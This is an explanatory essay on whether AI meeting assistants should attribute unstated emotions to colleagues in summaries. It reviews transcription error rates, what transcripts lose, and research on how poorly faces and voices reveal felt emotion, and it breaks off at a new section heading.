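# Should workplace AI assistants infer colleagues' emotions when summarizing meetings?

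## What meeting assistants write about people

A meeting assistant is software that transcribes a meeting and uses a large language model, a program that produces text in response to instructions, to summarize the meeting or answer questions about it. Well-known examples include Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini for Workspace and Zoom AI Companion, which together reach millions of business meetings a day, according to *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026). A meeting assistant typically produces a page of text listing the topics, the decisions and who promised to do what.

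A meeting assistant may write that someone agreed to a new date, that she left early, or that she was annoyed. Anyone with the recording can check that she agreed and left early, but they can't check her annoyance in the same way if she never mentioned it. In that case the assistant has made an emotion inference, which is a conclusion that a person is in an emotional state they have not stated. The word "annoyed" is the emotion label that records the inference. Whether assistants should put such labels into workplace records is partly a question of accuracy and partly one of fairness and law. A more basic question is how much evidence about a person the language model still has when it starts to write.

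### From recording to summary

Meeting assistants start by recording the meeting. Some join a video call as a visible participant, and others run inside the meeting platform. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, reported for the Associated Press that people can also bring their own notetaking device, and others in the meeting may not know it is recording them.

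Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. Engineers usually judge it by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, measured this rate for the notetaking company Otter.ai on 238 simulated meetings. They had generated the scripts and voices themselves, so they knew exactly what each "speaker" had said. Working from audio alone, a set of OpenAI models had an error rate of 16.2% and a set of Google models 9.9%. Synthetic voices are steadier than real ones, and Porada and colleagues warn that the figures are good for comparing systems and conditions, not for predicting errors in a real office. The mistakes were mostly in names, numbers and technical terms. For example, "pacs.008", the identifier of a banking message, was once transcribed as "PAX eight".

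Next the software has to work out who spoke. This step, called diarization, cuts the recording into stretches that seem to come from a single voice and groups them by speaker. Many notetakers do this by computing a voiceprint, a profile of one person's voice. The result is a transcript with labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". To replace "Speaker 2" with a name, the software needs a stored voice sample, a list of invited people, or somebody saying the name aloud. In the simulated meetings, the OpenAI models gave a task to the right person 48.5% of the time with audio alone, and 69.0% of the time when they also had voice samples, name lists, slides and emails. The Google models went from 6.9% to 63.0% under a stricter scoring rule that required the exact name. One fictional employee, Devon Ashby, appeared as "Bevan" when the system had only the audio and as "Devin" when it also had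 its notes from earlier meetings. The system got the name right only when it had the full set of company documents and voice samples.

Last, the language model receives the labelled transcript with an instruction and writes the summary, which may be a few highlights or structured minutes (*Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, a 2023 study of a meeting recap system, tried both and found uses for each). The summary reads smoothly even when the transcript is poor. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, describes a test using the competing systems' transcripts of the same office meetings. Their error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%, counting words credited to the wrong speaker as errors. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, turn each transcript into a summary of about 200 words that stated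 who said what. Automatic grading found little difference between the summaries. The researchers also deliberately damaged correct transcripts, and report that grades dropped appreciably when they deleted half of the words at random, but not when they only shuffled the speakers.

This robustness helps readers who want to know what the meeting decided, but it is bad for the people in the summary. A sentence that names the wrong person is wrong about both that person and the one it should have named, and readers can't detect the mistake from the sentence's style.

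Most assistants also answer questions after the meeting. Microsoft's help page for Copilot in Teams, its meeting software, suggests asking how a particular participant responded to a proposal, and an older version of the page offered "What was the mood of the meeting?" The model may have only two or three relevant lines of transcript from which to answer. Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft looked for the questions that assistants get wrong. Their program generated natural questions about 20 meeting transcripts, scored the answers, and aimed its next questions at the kinds of reasoning that had already caused errors. It found faulty answers at a rate of 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for the small GPT-4.1-mini. Ordinary questions would produce fewer failures, because the program targeted weak spots; in a comparison, it found about two and a half times as many failures as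 random questions did. More relevant here, over 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrase, unjustified quantities or words credited to the wrong speaker. The assistants seldom failed because they could not find a fact, and had more trouble identifying what people were doing when they said something.

### What a transcript leaves out

Speech carries information in its pitch, timing and loudness, which linguists call prosody. The same words can be a question or a statement depending on pitch, and *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) points out that the same sentence can signal quite different emotional states. Little of this survives transcription. Speech recognizers are trained to get the words right, and *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), which describes an attempt to build a recognizer that keeps the prosody, identifies this training priority as the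 main obstacle. Transcripts also often omit sighs and silences, and they miss anything that happened only on screen because the audio never contained it.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives this loss an exact form. Call the audio A, its transcript T, and the thing one wants to know Y. The mutual information I(A;Y) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(T;Y) measures the same for the transcript. The difference between them is what Billa calls the acoustic surplus:

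ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

The transcript is enough for tasks where the surplus is close to zero. Billa places factual questions and sorting news stories by topic in this group, and "which date did they settle on?" would surely belong there too. Recognizing emotion and detecting sarcasm have a real surplus, so a system that reads only the transcript is missing part of the evidence for those tasks, however capable its language model is.

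Some newer models take audio directly, so they could in principle use the vocal cues that a transcript leaves out. In tests so far, they have used these cues partially. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models recordings of actors saying bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional voices. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right emotion from the audio 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. Billa compared four audio models with systems that transcribe first at recognizing seven emotions in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. Gemini 2.0 Flash, working from the audio, was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the best transcribe-first system. The three open audio models did worse than both. All of these models are now some generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about the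 newest assistants.

Peng and Nuchged offer an explanation that may still hold when the scores are out of date. They examined the internal states of four open audio models as the models processed speech with the same words but different delivery. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could read the correct category (happy or sad, question or statement) from the model's late layers. But the final answers only partly reflected this information and mostly followed the words.

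Video adds faces, gestures and a record of who turned their camera off. It also turns faces into data, which matters because European law distinguishes between noting a smile and inferring happiness from it.

### One meeting, three parties

In an invented meeting that illustrates these points, Dana asks to move the launch to the 14th. Priya answers, "Fine. We'll do it your way. Again." and turns her camera off. Marcus says, "I'm worried about testing time."

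An assistant that works from the transcript would probably have all the words here, but it would have no information about the camera unless the meeting platform logs it and passes it on. The software also added the full stops in Priya's remark. "Fine, we'll do it your way again" has the same seven words in the same order and sounds much friendlier, so a reader who finds the written version icy may be reacting partly to punctuation that a speech recognizer added.

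The user, the colleague and the employer all have a stake in what the assistant writes next. Suppose Dana asks it that afternoon, "How did Priya respond to the new date?" Dana is the user, and Priya is the colleague, a participant whom the answer describes but who did not ask for the description. The employer deploys the tool, sets its rules and often keeps the records.

Dana and Priya are in unequal positions. Dana gets the answer and can ask again in different words. Priya may never learn that anyone asked, because according to Microsoft, a participant's chat with Copilot during a Teams meeting is private. The meeting's organizer decides, within the employer's policy, whether people can use Copilot in it. The roles can also overlap. If Dana is Priya's manager, Dana also has a say in Priya's next review. If Priya asks the assistant how she herself came across, she is the user, and much of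 the difficulty disappears.

### Five kinds of statement

The answer to Dana's question, or the summary that goes to everybody, could contain sentences of five kinds.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation or reported self-report | "Marcus said he was worried about testing time." | The words in the recording |
| Observable behaviour | "Priya turned her camera off after answering." | The video or the platform's log |
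| Stance | "Priya agreed to the 14th." | Her words, in the light of what Dana proposed |
| Attributed emotion | "Priya was resentful." | Priya's own account, which the recording lacks |
| Attributed trait or motive | "Priya is difficult to work with"; "Priya turned her camera off to make a point." | Evidence from far outside the meeting, if anything |

A self-report is what people say about their own feelings. An assistant that writes "Marcus said he was worried" claims only that he said it, which is true even if Marcus was exaggerating to get the testers another week. If the assistant writes "Marcus was worried", it claims that he felt the worry, which is a slightly bigger claim, though his own words still support it.

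Observable behaviour is what a recording shows without interpretation, such as words spoken, a laugh, a raised voice or someone leaving early. A recording can show that Priya's camera went dark, but the reason has to be inferred. She may have been angry, or the doorbell may have rung.

Stance is a person's position on a proposal, such as support or objection. Reporting it takes some interpretation, but of a commitment the person made in front of others. Priya expresses two positions. She accepts the date ("We'll do it"), so "Priya objected to the 14th" would be false. She also remarks that the decision follows Dana's preference and that this has happened before. "Priya agreed to the 14th and said that the team was again doing it Dana's way" covers both. It gives Dana most of what she needs to decide whether to talk to Priya, without an emotion label.

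Attributing an emotion to someone goes further, because it describes a state that the person did not claim. Attributing a trait or motive goes further still, because it describes what the person is like or was trying to do, and a reader may keep it in mind in meetings unrelated to the launch.

Everyday language blurs the differences between feelings, expressions, moods and sentiment. A feeling is what a person experiences. An expression is an outward sign in the face, voice or words, which may not match what the person feels. A mood is a longer-lasting background state that need not be about anything in particular, though people also use the word for the atmosphere of a group. Software developers use "sentiment" to mean a program's rating of a piece of text as positive, negative or neutral, sometimes with a named emotion attached.

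These can all differ. A sentiment program might well score "Fine. We'll do it your way." as mildly positive. Priya's voice might sound flat, and her mood might be excellent apart from this one launch. She could feel anger about the date, boredom, or relief that the discussion is over, but in each case her stance is agreement.

### Verbs, idioms, sarcasm and the mood of the room

The five kinds are harder to tell apart in real summaries than in a table, most often because of the verbs. A workable test is to replace the verb with "said", add whatever the recording shows about how the person spoke, and check what part of the original verb's meaning is still missing.

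"Pushed back" adds almost nothing to what a recording can show. It describes a stance and is fair wherever someone disagreed. It would be wrong about Priya, who gave way, and in a summary about a launch date some readers will take it to mean "postponed". "Complained" adds a little more. "Marcus complained about testing time" has the same content as "Marcus raised testing time", but it also hints that he was disgruntled and perhaps that his point was petty. "Snapped" adds the most. A recording can show that an answer was quick and loud, but "snapped" also means that the speaker was angry, so "Priya snapped at Dana" labels Priya's emotion.

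In an office, "I'm worried about testing time" often just means "I think the schedule is too short", so Marcus may be perfectly calm when he says it. The safe course is to quote him by name or report his stance, as in "Marcus raised a concern about testing time." Both versions are accurate even if he was calm, but "Marcus was anxious" would then be false, and it replaces "worried" with a stronger word.

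Small changes to what someone said about their feelings are easy to miss in a summary. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had linguists mark errors in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model. In one example, a speaker called Jane does not want to "stress out" and proposes meeting at 4:30 instead of 5. The summary said that Jane was "worried about the travel time" and that she suggested meeting later. They classify this as a logical error, and the obvious mistake is "later", since 4:30 is before 5. They do not comment separately on the change from not wanting to stress out to being worried.

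Summaries can also miss sarcasm. Taken literally, Priya's answer expresses agreement, even deference, but many people would hear the opposite of deference in it. A summary that takes her words at face value ("Priya was happy to follow Dana's plan") makes the same mistake as one Ferracane and colleagues found, which reported that a speaker liked a performance she was mocking.

Adding sound to a transcript does not reliably make a model better at detecting sarcasm. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, gave two audio models clips from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, first as transcripts and then with the sound added. With sound, the larger model missed less sarcasm but labelled more sincere clips as sarcastic. These additional false alarms amounted to 8.6% of all clips in Chinese and 9.8% in English. False alarms were concentrated in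 speech with raised pitch and irregular pauses, even though the real sarcasm in the English clips tended to have lower pitch. Altering only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips raised the false alarm rate to as much as 60%, and the same changes also caused false alarms in Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Such a system would be prone to misread a colleague who speaks in a high voice with irregular pauses. Even careful human listeners sometimes need more than sound. In the evaluation of *ProSarc* (2026), a sarcasm detector that uses only audio, people reviewed the 50 clips about which the system was least certain and found that 24% required visual cues.

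A meeting assistant can quote an ambiguous remark instead of interpreting its tone. If it quotes Priya saying "Fine. We'll do it your way. Again.", it does not have to decide whether she was being sarcastic. Dana, who was at the meeting and knows Priya, can judge for herself. Someone who missed the meeting has less to go on, but can still read Priya's actual words.

"The room was tense" can single out one person even though it names nobody. In this three-person meeting, Marcus has said what worries him and Dana has got her date, so most readers will assume it refers to Priya. In a company-wide call with 400 people, the same sentence would single out no one, but it would be just as hard to verify. Such sentences usually summarize things that a recording could show, such as a long silence, clipped answers, or a camera going dark. An assistant can report these directly when they matter to the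 purpose of the summary.

### The objection that every summary interprets

A sceptic can reply that singling out emotion words seems arbitrary because every summary involves interpretation. Including Priya's remark and leaving out the chat about lunch is a choice, and writing "agreed" when she said "Fine" interprets what she meant. Even a sentence built entirely from observable facts can suggest an emotion. "Priya agreed and immediately turned her camera off" contains no emotion label, but readers will supply one.

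The research gives this objection a good deal of support. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and product reviews with their sources, and found that most of the models it tested changed the framing in roughly 15% of cases, and one small model in 34.5%. Those models are now old, but nothing suggests that newer ones have solved the problem. Ferracane and colleagues found that about 38% of the errors in language models' summaries were "circumstantial inferences", plausible claims that the dialogue suggests but never states. They add that some of these are reasonable. People leave out what their listeners already know, so a summary for outsiders sometimes has to supply it. The harm a wrong guess does depends on the setting, and they contrast inferring a family relationship from small talk with inferring that a patient has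 diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar.

A blanket ban on inference would also throw out good summaries. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade texts that human annotators had already judged. The model passed 80.6% of the answers and news summaries that the annotators considered faithful to their sources when it gave an open-ended verdict, but only 41.2% when a text had to pass all ten items on a strict checklist. More than half of the faithful answers failed the check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports, because the annotators had accepted a little synthesis. The drop was smaller but still substantial for good summaries of chats and meetings, from 91.1% to 76.7%.

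The sceptic is right that interpretation comes in degrees and that a rule against all of it would fail. "Said", "remarked", "complained" and "snapped" are increasingly interpretive, and two sensible editors could disagree about where to stop. But whether a summary attributes an emotion the speaker never claimed is a yes-or-no question, which the transcript can answer. Marcus said he was worried, whereas Priya never said she was resentful, so "Priya was resentful" is the assistant's inference. When a verb such as "snapped" implies an emotion, an editor can also check whether the speaker claimed to feel it.

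The check does not catch a summary that hints at an emotion through the facts it selects, such as that Priya's camera went off. Readers given that fact can still consider other explanations, such as the doorbell, whereas readers told that she was resentful have only the conclusion. If the camera has no bearing on the summary's purpose, that is reason enough to leave it out.

The check shows where a label came from, but it does not show that a label is false. "Worried" came from Marcus, who can confirm it or take it back. Nobody in the meeting was the source of "resentful", though Priya may well be resentful, and many people would guess that she is. Tracing claims to their source is ordinary engineering. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), for example, describes a summarizer with a separate stage in which a model compares each extracted fact with the transcript and flags unsupported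 assumptions and inferences.

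## What makes an emotion label correct: evidence from faces and voices

Suppose an assistant writes that Priya was resentful, and someone wants to check. Researchers who build emotion-recognition systems face this problem with every recording they use. They need a ground truth, the standard for judging whether an emotion label is correct. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so researchers ask the person, ask people who watched or listened, or measure the person's bodily responses.

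### Three ways to check a label

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence on faces and feelings, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded that no measure of the body or brain, alone or in combination, reliably tells one emotion from another. For example, skin conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises in other emotions. The approach is also circular. A sensor records a pulse without relying on anyone's opinion, but to find the bodily signature of anger, researchers must already know which participants were angry. They usually learn that by asking them or by assuming that the situation would anger anyone.

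A self-report comes from the only person with direct access to the feeling, but it can still be wrong or incomplete. People can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words. In a meeting, they may also have good reasons not to tell their boss how they feel. Even an honest answer can leave out a lot when it is limited to one word. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026), a study of ways to record emotions, compared quick labels with longer accounts by the same people. One participant chose the single label "Depressed" and then described a conflict with a spouse who would not listen, physical distress and exhaustion from trying to fix things. An assistant that describes someone's emotion in one word leaves out just as much, and that person has not chosen the word.

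Observers are the most convenient source of emotion labels, because developers can play the same clip to several strangers and average their answers. *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes this as the usual method for speech datasets. However, observers may agree on a wrong label. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports that listeners agreed more about actors' improvised scenes than their scripted ones, but identified the emotion correctly less often. The paper suggests that differences in how intensely the actors played the scripted scenes may explain much of this, so the result is weak evidence that improvised speech is harder to recognize, but it still shows that agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

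Outsiders usually miss some emotions. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in simulated customer-service conversations labelled the emotions in their own messages, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. For admiration, fear and relief, only the participants reported the emotion in more than 70% of cases.

### Matching the observers and missing the speaker

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well models trained on observers' ratings predict self-reports. They trained the models on strangers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on MuSE, a set of recordings in which people speak freely for about two minutes and rate their own state straight afterwards. The ratings cover valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited).

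The score is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For two sets of ratings x and y, it is

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

It equals 1 when the two sets are identical and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it is lower when a system gets the ups and downs right but rates everyone too high.

| Comparison on the MuSE recordings | Activation | Valence |
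|---|---|---|
| Audio model and strangers' ratings | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Audio model and speakers' self-reports | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Strangers' ratings and speakers' self-reports | −0.04 | 0.30 |

The model detects excitement moderately well when judged by the strangers' ratings, but not at all when judged by the speakers' own reports. This is because the strangers' ratings of excitement were themselves unrelated to how excited the speakers said they were (bottom row), so a system that copied those ratings perfectly would also score −0.04.

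A more capable model would have to learn from self-reports to overcome this limit, because getting better at predicting what observers say would not be enough. El-Tawil and colleagues know of only two audio datasets with self-reports on these scales, MuSE and IEMOCAP. When they trained the audio model further on IEMOCAP, its valence score on MuSE fell from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations.

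In IEMOCAP itself, the strangers and the speakers agreed much more closely, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But these speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly observers too. El-Tawil and colleagues think this timing probably explains the difference. A vendor could therefore report a good or poor score depending on when it asked people how they felt.

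El-Tawil and colleagues found one large exception. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate from 1 to 5 how much each passage mattered personally to the speaker. In passages rated 5, the same model's estimates of valence reached a CCC of 0.8 with self-reports on MuSE, compared with 0.49 at level 4 and near zero at levels 1 and 2. So when people talk about something that matters deeply to them, a model can estimate fairly accurately whether they feel good or bad about it. Most discussions of launch dates would probably rate lower, though a meeting about redundancies might not. Judging whether someone feels good or bad is also much less specific than labelling them "resentful".

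### Four tests for reading a face

Barrett and colleagues set out what evidence would justify labeling someone's emotion from their face. They call inferring happiness from a smile a reverse inference. It depends on p(happy | smile), the probability that a smiling person is happy. Most experiments instead measure p(smile | happy), the probability that a happy person smiles, which can be very different.

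A facial movement is a reliable sign of anger if people usually make it when they are angry. Following earlier researchers, Barrett and colleagues count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. The movement is specific to anger if people rarely make it when they are not angry. If Marcus scowls every time he is angry but also every time he reads a spreadsheet, his scowl is reliable but not specific, and Dana can learn almost nothing from it about whether he is angry.

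Generalizability means that the pattern holds for other people in other circumstances. A result from American students in a laboratory might not hold for a tired engineer on a video call from Osaka. Validity means that the person really is in the state that the label names. A hundred viewers could all see resentment in Priya's face when she was squinting because the sun was in her eyes. Barrett and colleagues note that studies almost never address validity. When a movement fails any of the four tests, they recommend describing it neutrally, as a smile or a scowl, which separates observable behaviour from attributed emotion.

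### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and four co-authors examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which are by far the most studied emotions. They looked separately at how people move their faces during an emotion and at what viewers infer from faces.

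A meta-analysis that pooled 76 earlier studies, with 4,487 participants, found that people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% for single emotions. Reported figures for anger vary. Barrett gave "approximately 25 per cent" in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, a figure that includes people who made only part of a scowl. At any of these rates, a system that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

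There is no good overall estimate of how often a scowl means something other than anger, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe specificity as "largely unknown". They note that people scowl when confused or concentrating, and that viewers call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" when they hear a story that fits. Many people in meetings are concentrating on a screen, so a scowl there may not indicate anger.

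Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. This includes the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which psychologists have long treated as the mark of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a re-examination of the literature, found no study that clearly supports treating the smile purely as a sign of felt pleasure. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which a frustrating task and a delightful one both made participants smile.

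Whether people in different cultures appear to read faces the same way depends heavily on how researchers ask them. When viewers in industrialized countries see a posed face and a short list of emotion words, most pick the expected word. Agreement falls when viewers answer in their own words. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat of attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers use to represent fear. When the Hadza of Tanzania described faces in their own words, they called a scowling face angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotions.

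Even within a single culture, the face a person makes can depend on whether they are at work or at home, who else is present, what just happened and how they slept. Barrett and colleagues conclude that commercial systems detect facial movements, not emotions, and that reading feelings from the face alone lacks a scientific basis no matter how sophisticated the algorithm is. The preamble to the EU's AI Act expresses similar doubts. Barrett and colleagues leave open the possibility that systems could do better by measuring many signals together, over time and in context.

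### A weak sign and a large effect

Durán and Fernández-Dols followed their earlier pooling of experiments with a fuller analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). On a scale where 1 would mean that the predicted face always accompanied the emotion, the average co-occurrence was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The link was closest for disgust and loosest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions studied do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces.

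A 2023 reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the link is up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the pooled results previously reported in social and personality psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out some relevant studies, including ones that followed the same person across several emotional moments.

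Both sides can be right because they are applying different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is a respectable finding about people in general, and it shows that faces are related to feelings. But differences in felt intensity then account for about 9% of the variation in faces (0.30 squared), which gives an assistant little help in labeling Priya's emotions correctly.

*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* gives some support to the objection about following the same person. The study compared competitive tennis players' feelings and expressions from point to point. Within players, the correlation between the two was 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative ones after lost points. With each extra unit of positive feeling, the odds that two independent coders would both see a positive expression almost doubled. These links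 are much stronger than those in the pooled studies, but tennis players are free to shout, whereas people at work tend to be more guarded. An observer can also tell from the score whether a player has reason to be pleased, a cue that meetings lack.

### What Ekman, Cowen and Keltner found

The belief that faces reveal emotions owes much to the psychologist Paul Ekman. In Papua New Guinea in the 1960s and 1970s, he and his colleagues asked members of the remote Fore people to show how their faces would look in situations such as the death of a child. As *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts, Americans recognized the poses, and researchers widely took this as evidence of six universal emotions.

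In one of these experiments, described by Barrett and colleagues, 34 American students watched videos of nine Fore people and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students identified happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%. For surprise (27%) and fear (18%), they did no better than chance. This is good evidence that people in very different cultures share some ideas about how to show an emotion on request. But the Fore were imagining the situations, so the results are weak evidence of what their faces do when they really feel something.

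Researchers in this tradition have since revised the theory. In the Emotion Researcher debate *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, found 13 distinctive facial patterns, some of which two emotions shared. Five emotions, including admiration, had no specific pattern. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors portraying detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial expressions.

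The best evidence that faces convey emotion now comes from very large datasets. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos while cameras recorded 45,231 facial reactions. The participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. The researchers could predict the average experience a video produced from the facial reactions to it "with remarkable accuracy". *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identified 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings, 12 of which matched the same emotion concepts in all six countries studied. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues also used machine learning to find facial expressions in real-world videos of events such as weddings and sports competitions. According to their paper's title, sixteen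 facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020).

Together these results seriously challenge the view that facial expressions are arbitrary, but they do not test whether a meeting assistant could infer what a colleague feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have mixed up three questions: which faces people make, how accurately others read the feeling behind them, and how others react to the face regardless of the feeling. The 28 patterns mostly concern what a face means to people who see it. The wedding videos link faces to occasions, but a guest who smiles at a wedding may be miserable.

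The experiment with 2,185 videos collected self-reports, but its accurate predictions were about averages of roughly twenty reactions per video, which largely cancel out individual differences. The same researchers found that expressions varied a great deal between individuals, and that only part of this variation reflected differences in what they felt. An assistant summarizing a meeting has only a single reaction from one colleague, so it can't average out these differences.

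### What an emotion word refers to

These disputes are partly about what makes an emotion label correct. On the basic-emotion view, "anger" names an inherited kind of state with typical signals, and Priya is angry if she is in that state, even if she sincerely denies it. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) contrasts this view with constructivist theories, in which people construct emotions socially. On those theories, whether Priya's discomfort counts as resentment depends partly on the concepts she and her culture use to make sense of it, so her own description carries more weight.

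Appraisal theories start from how a person evaluates an event, for example as unexpected or as an obstacle to a goal. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea that these evaluations directly produce particular facial movements, and that observers work back from the movements to the evaluations and only then to an emotion. A raised eyebrow might then show that Priya did not expect the new date, a more modest claim than any emotion label. Alan Fridlund, who debated Keltner and Cordaro and James Russell in *Emotion Researcher*, treats facial displays as social moves, so Priya's scowl would be a signal for Dana to back off, whatever Priya was feeling.

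None of the theories treats one expression as proof of one emotion, so designers of meeting software don't have to settle which theory is correct. Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner and Cordaro themselves as denying any one-to-one match between particular facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion.

### Acted voices and ordinary voices

A meeting assistant is more likely to have usable sound than a clear view of everyone's face, but much of the research on emotion in voices uses actors. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a survey of speech emotion recognition, found that four of the six popular datasets it examined contain acted emotions. Developers often use acted recordings for applications that must handle spontaneous speech.

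Systems that label emotions in speech are less accurate when the speakers are not professional actors. *MAJIC* (2026) found that an existing method was right about 85% of the time for professional actors but 65% of the time for people without acting training. The accuracy of a system that used both sound and words fell from 88% to 44%. The actors varied their pitch over a much wider range, and their emotions formed distinct acoustic patterns, while the other speakers' patterns overlapped.

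Technical fixes have not closed the gap between acted and natural speech. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tests methods that let a trained model adjust to new recordings as it processes them. Most of these methods brought minimal improvement when the models moved from acted to natural emotion. The "natural" speech was dialogue improvised by actors for the IEMOCAP dataset, so speech in a real office would probably be harder still.

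A good accuracy figure can also hide a failure to detect emotion, because most natural speech is neutral or only weakly emotional, as the thesis *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) notes. If 85 of 100 remarks in a meeting are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" is 85% accurate and never finds an emotion. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available models on recordings of real medical appointments. The models' accuracy on the most common category was misleading because they found few of the less common emotions. The study judged the models against a consensus among researchers, so even a good score would not have shown what the patients felt.

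### Newer models, tested on video and conversation

Multimodal models, which can process video, sound and text together, have made it much easier to ask for an emotion label, but many of their tests still use performances. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the intensity of emotion in video clips of actors. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the average ratings of human coders, scoring around 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that the models have learned something about how performances look to an audience, but the test cannot show whether they can identify what anyone feels.

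*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* also used enacted emotions to test three Gemini models, which had to choose from a fixed list of answers. It reports a bias towards positive emotions. The researchers warn that enactments may miss the subtlety of spontaneous emotion and that a fixed list makes the task easier. Larger benchmarks cover more situations. *MME-Emotion* (2025) has over 6,000 video clips and eight kinds of task, and found that general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and specialist emotion models can perform comparably. Even with more clips, researchers still need to ask the people in them how they felt.

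El-Tawil and colleagues tested general-purpose language models against speakers' self-reports of emotion in spontaneous speech. From transcripts of the MuSE recordings, gpt-oss-20B reached a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation. It is a small open model, and the best current systems are far more capable. Human observers reached 0.35 for valence when El-Tawil and colleagues averaged their ratings over each recording. On this material, the model therefore matched self-reported valence about as well as the observers did, though neither matched it closely.

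*PAIR* (October 2026) reports the most favourable recent result, for a conversational companion that estimates users' emotional states as they talk about their own experiences. Its initial estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.68 for valence and 0.54 for dominance, the sense of being in control. Arousal, which is much the same as activation, was again harder to estimate. Fourteen participants described cases where the companion inferred a feeling or its cause even though they had not used an emotion word. One said it had identified "what was responsible" for an emotion she could not name.

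That result is a success for emotion inference, and it shows that a guess can have value even when the speaker doesn't name an emotion. But the participants were discussing their feelings with a system that responded to them, and they could see how it interpreted their answers. Priya, in contrast, said seven words to Dana about a launch date, and the assistant would be describing her to someone else.

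## Reading emotion from a transcript

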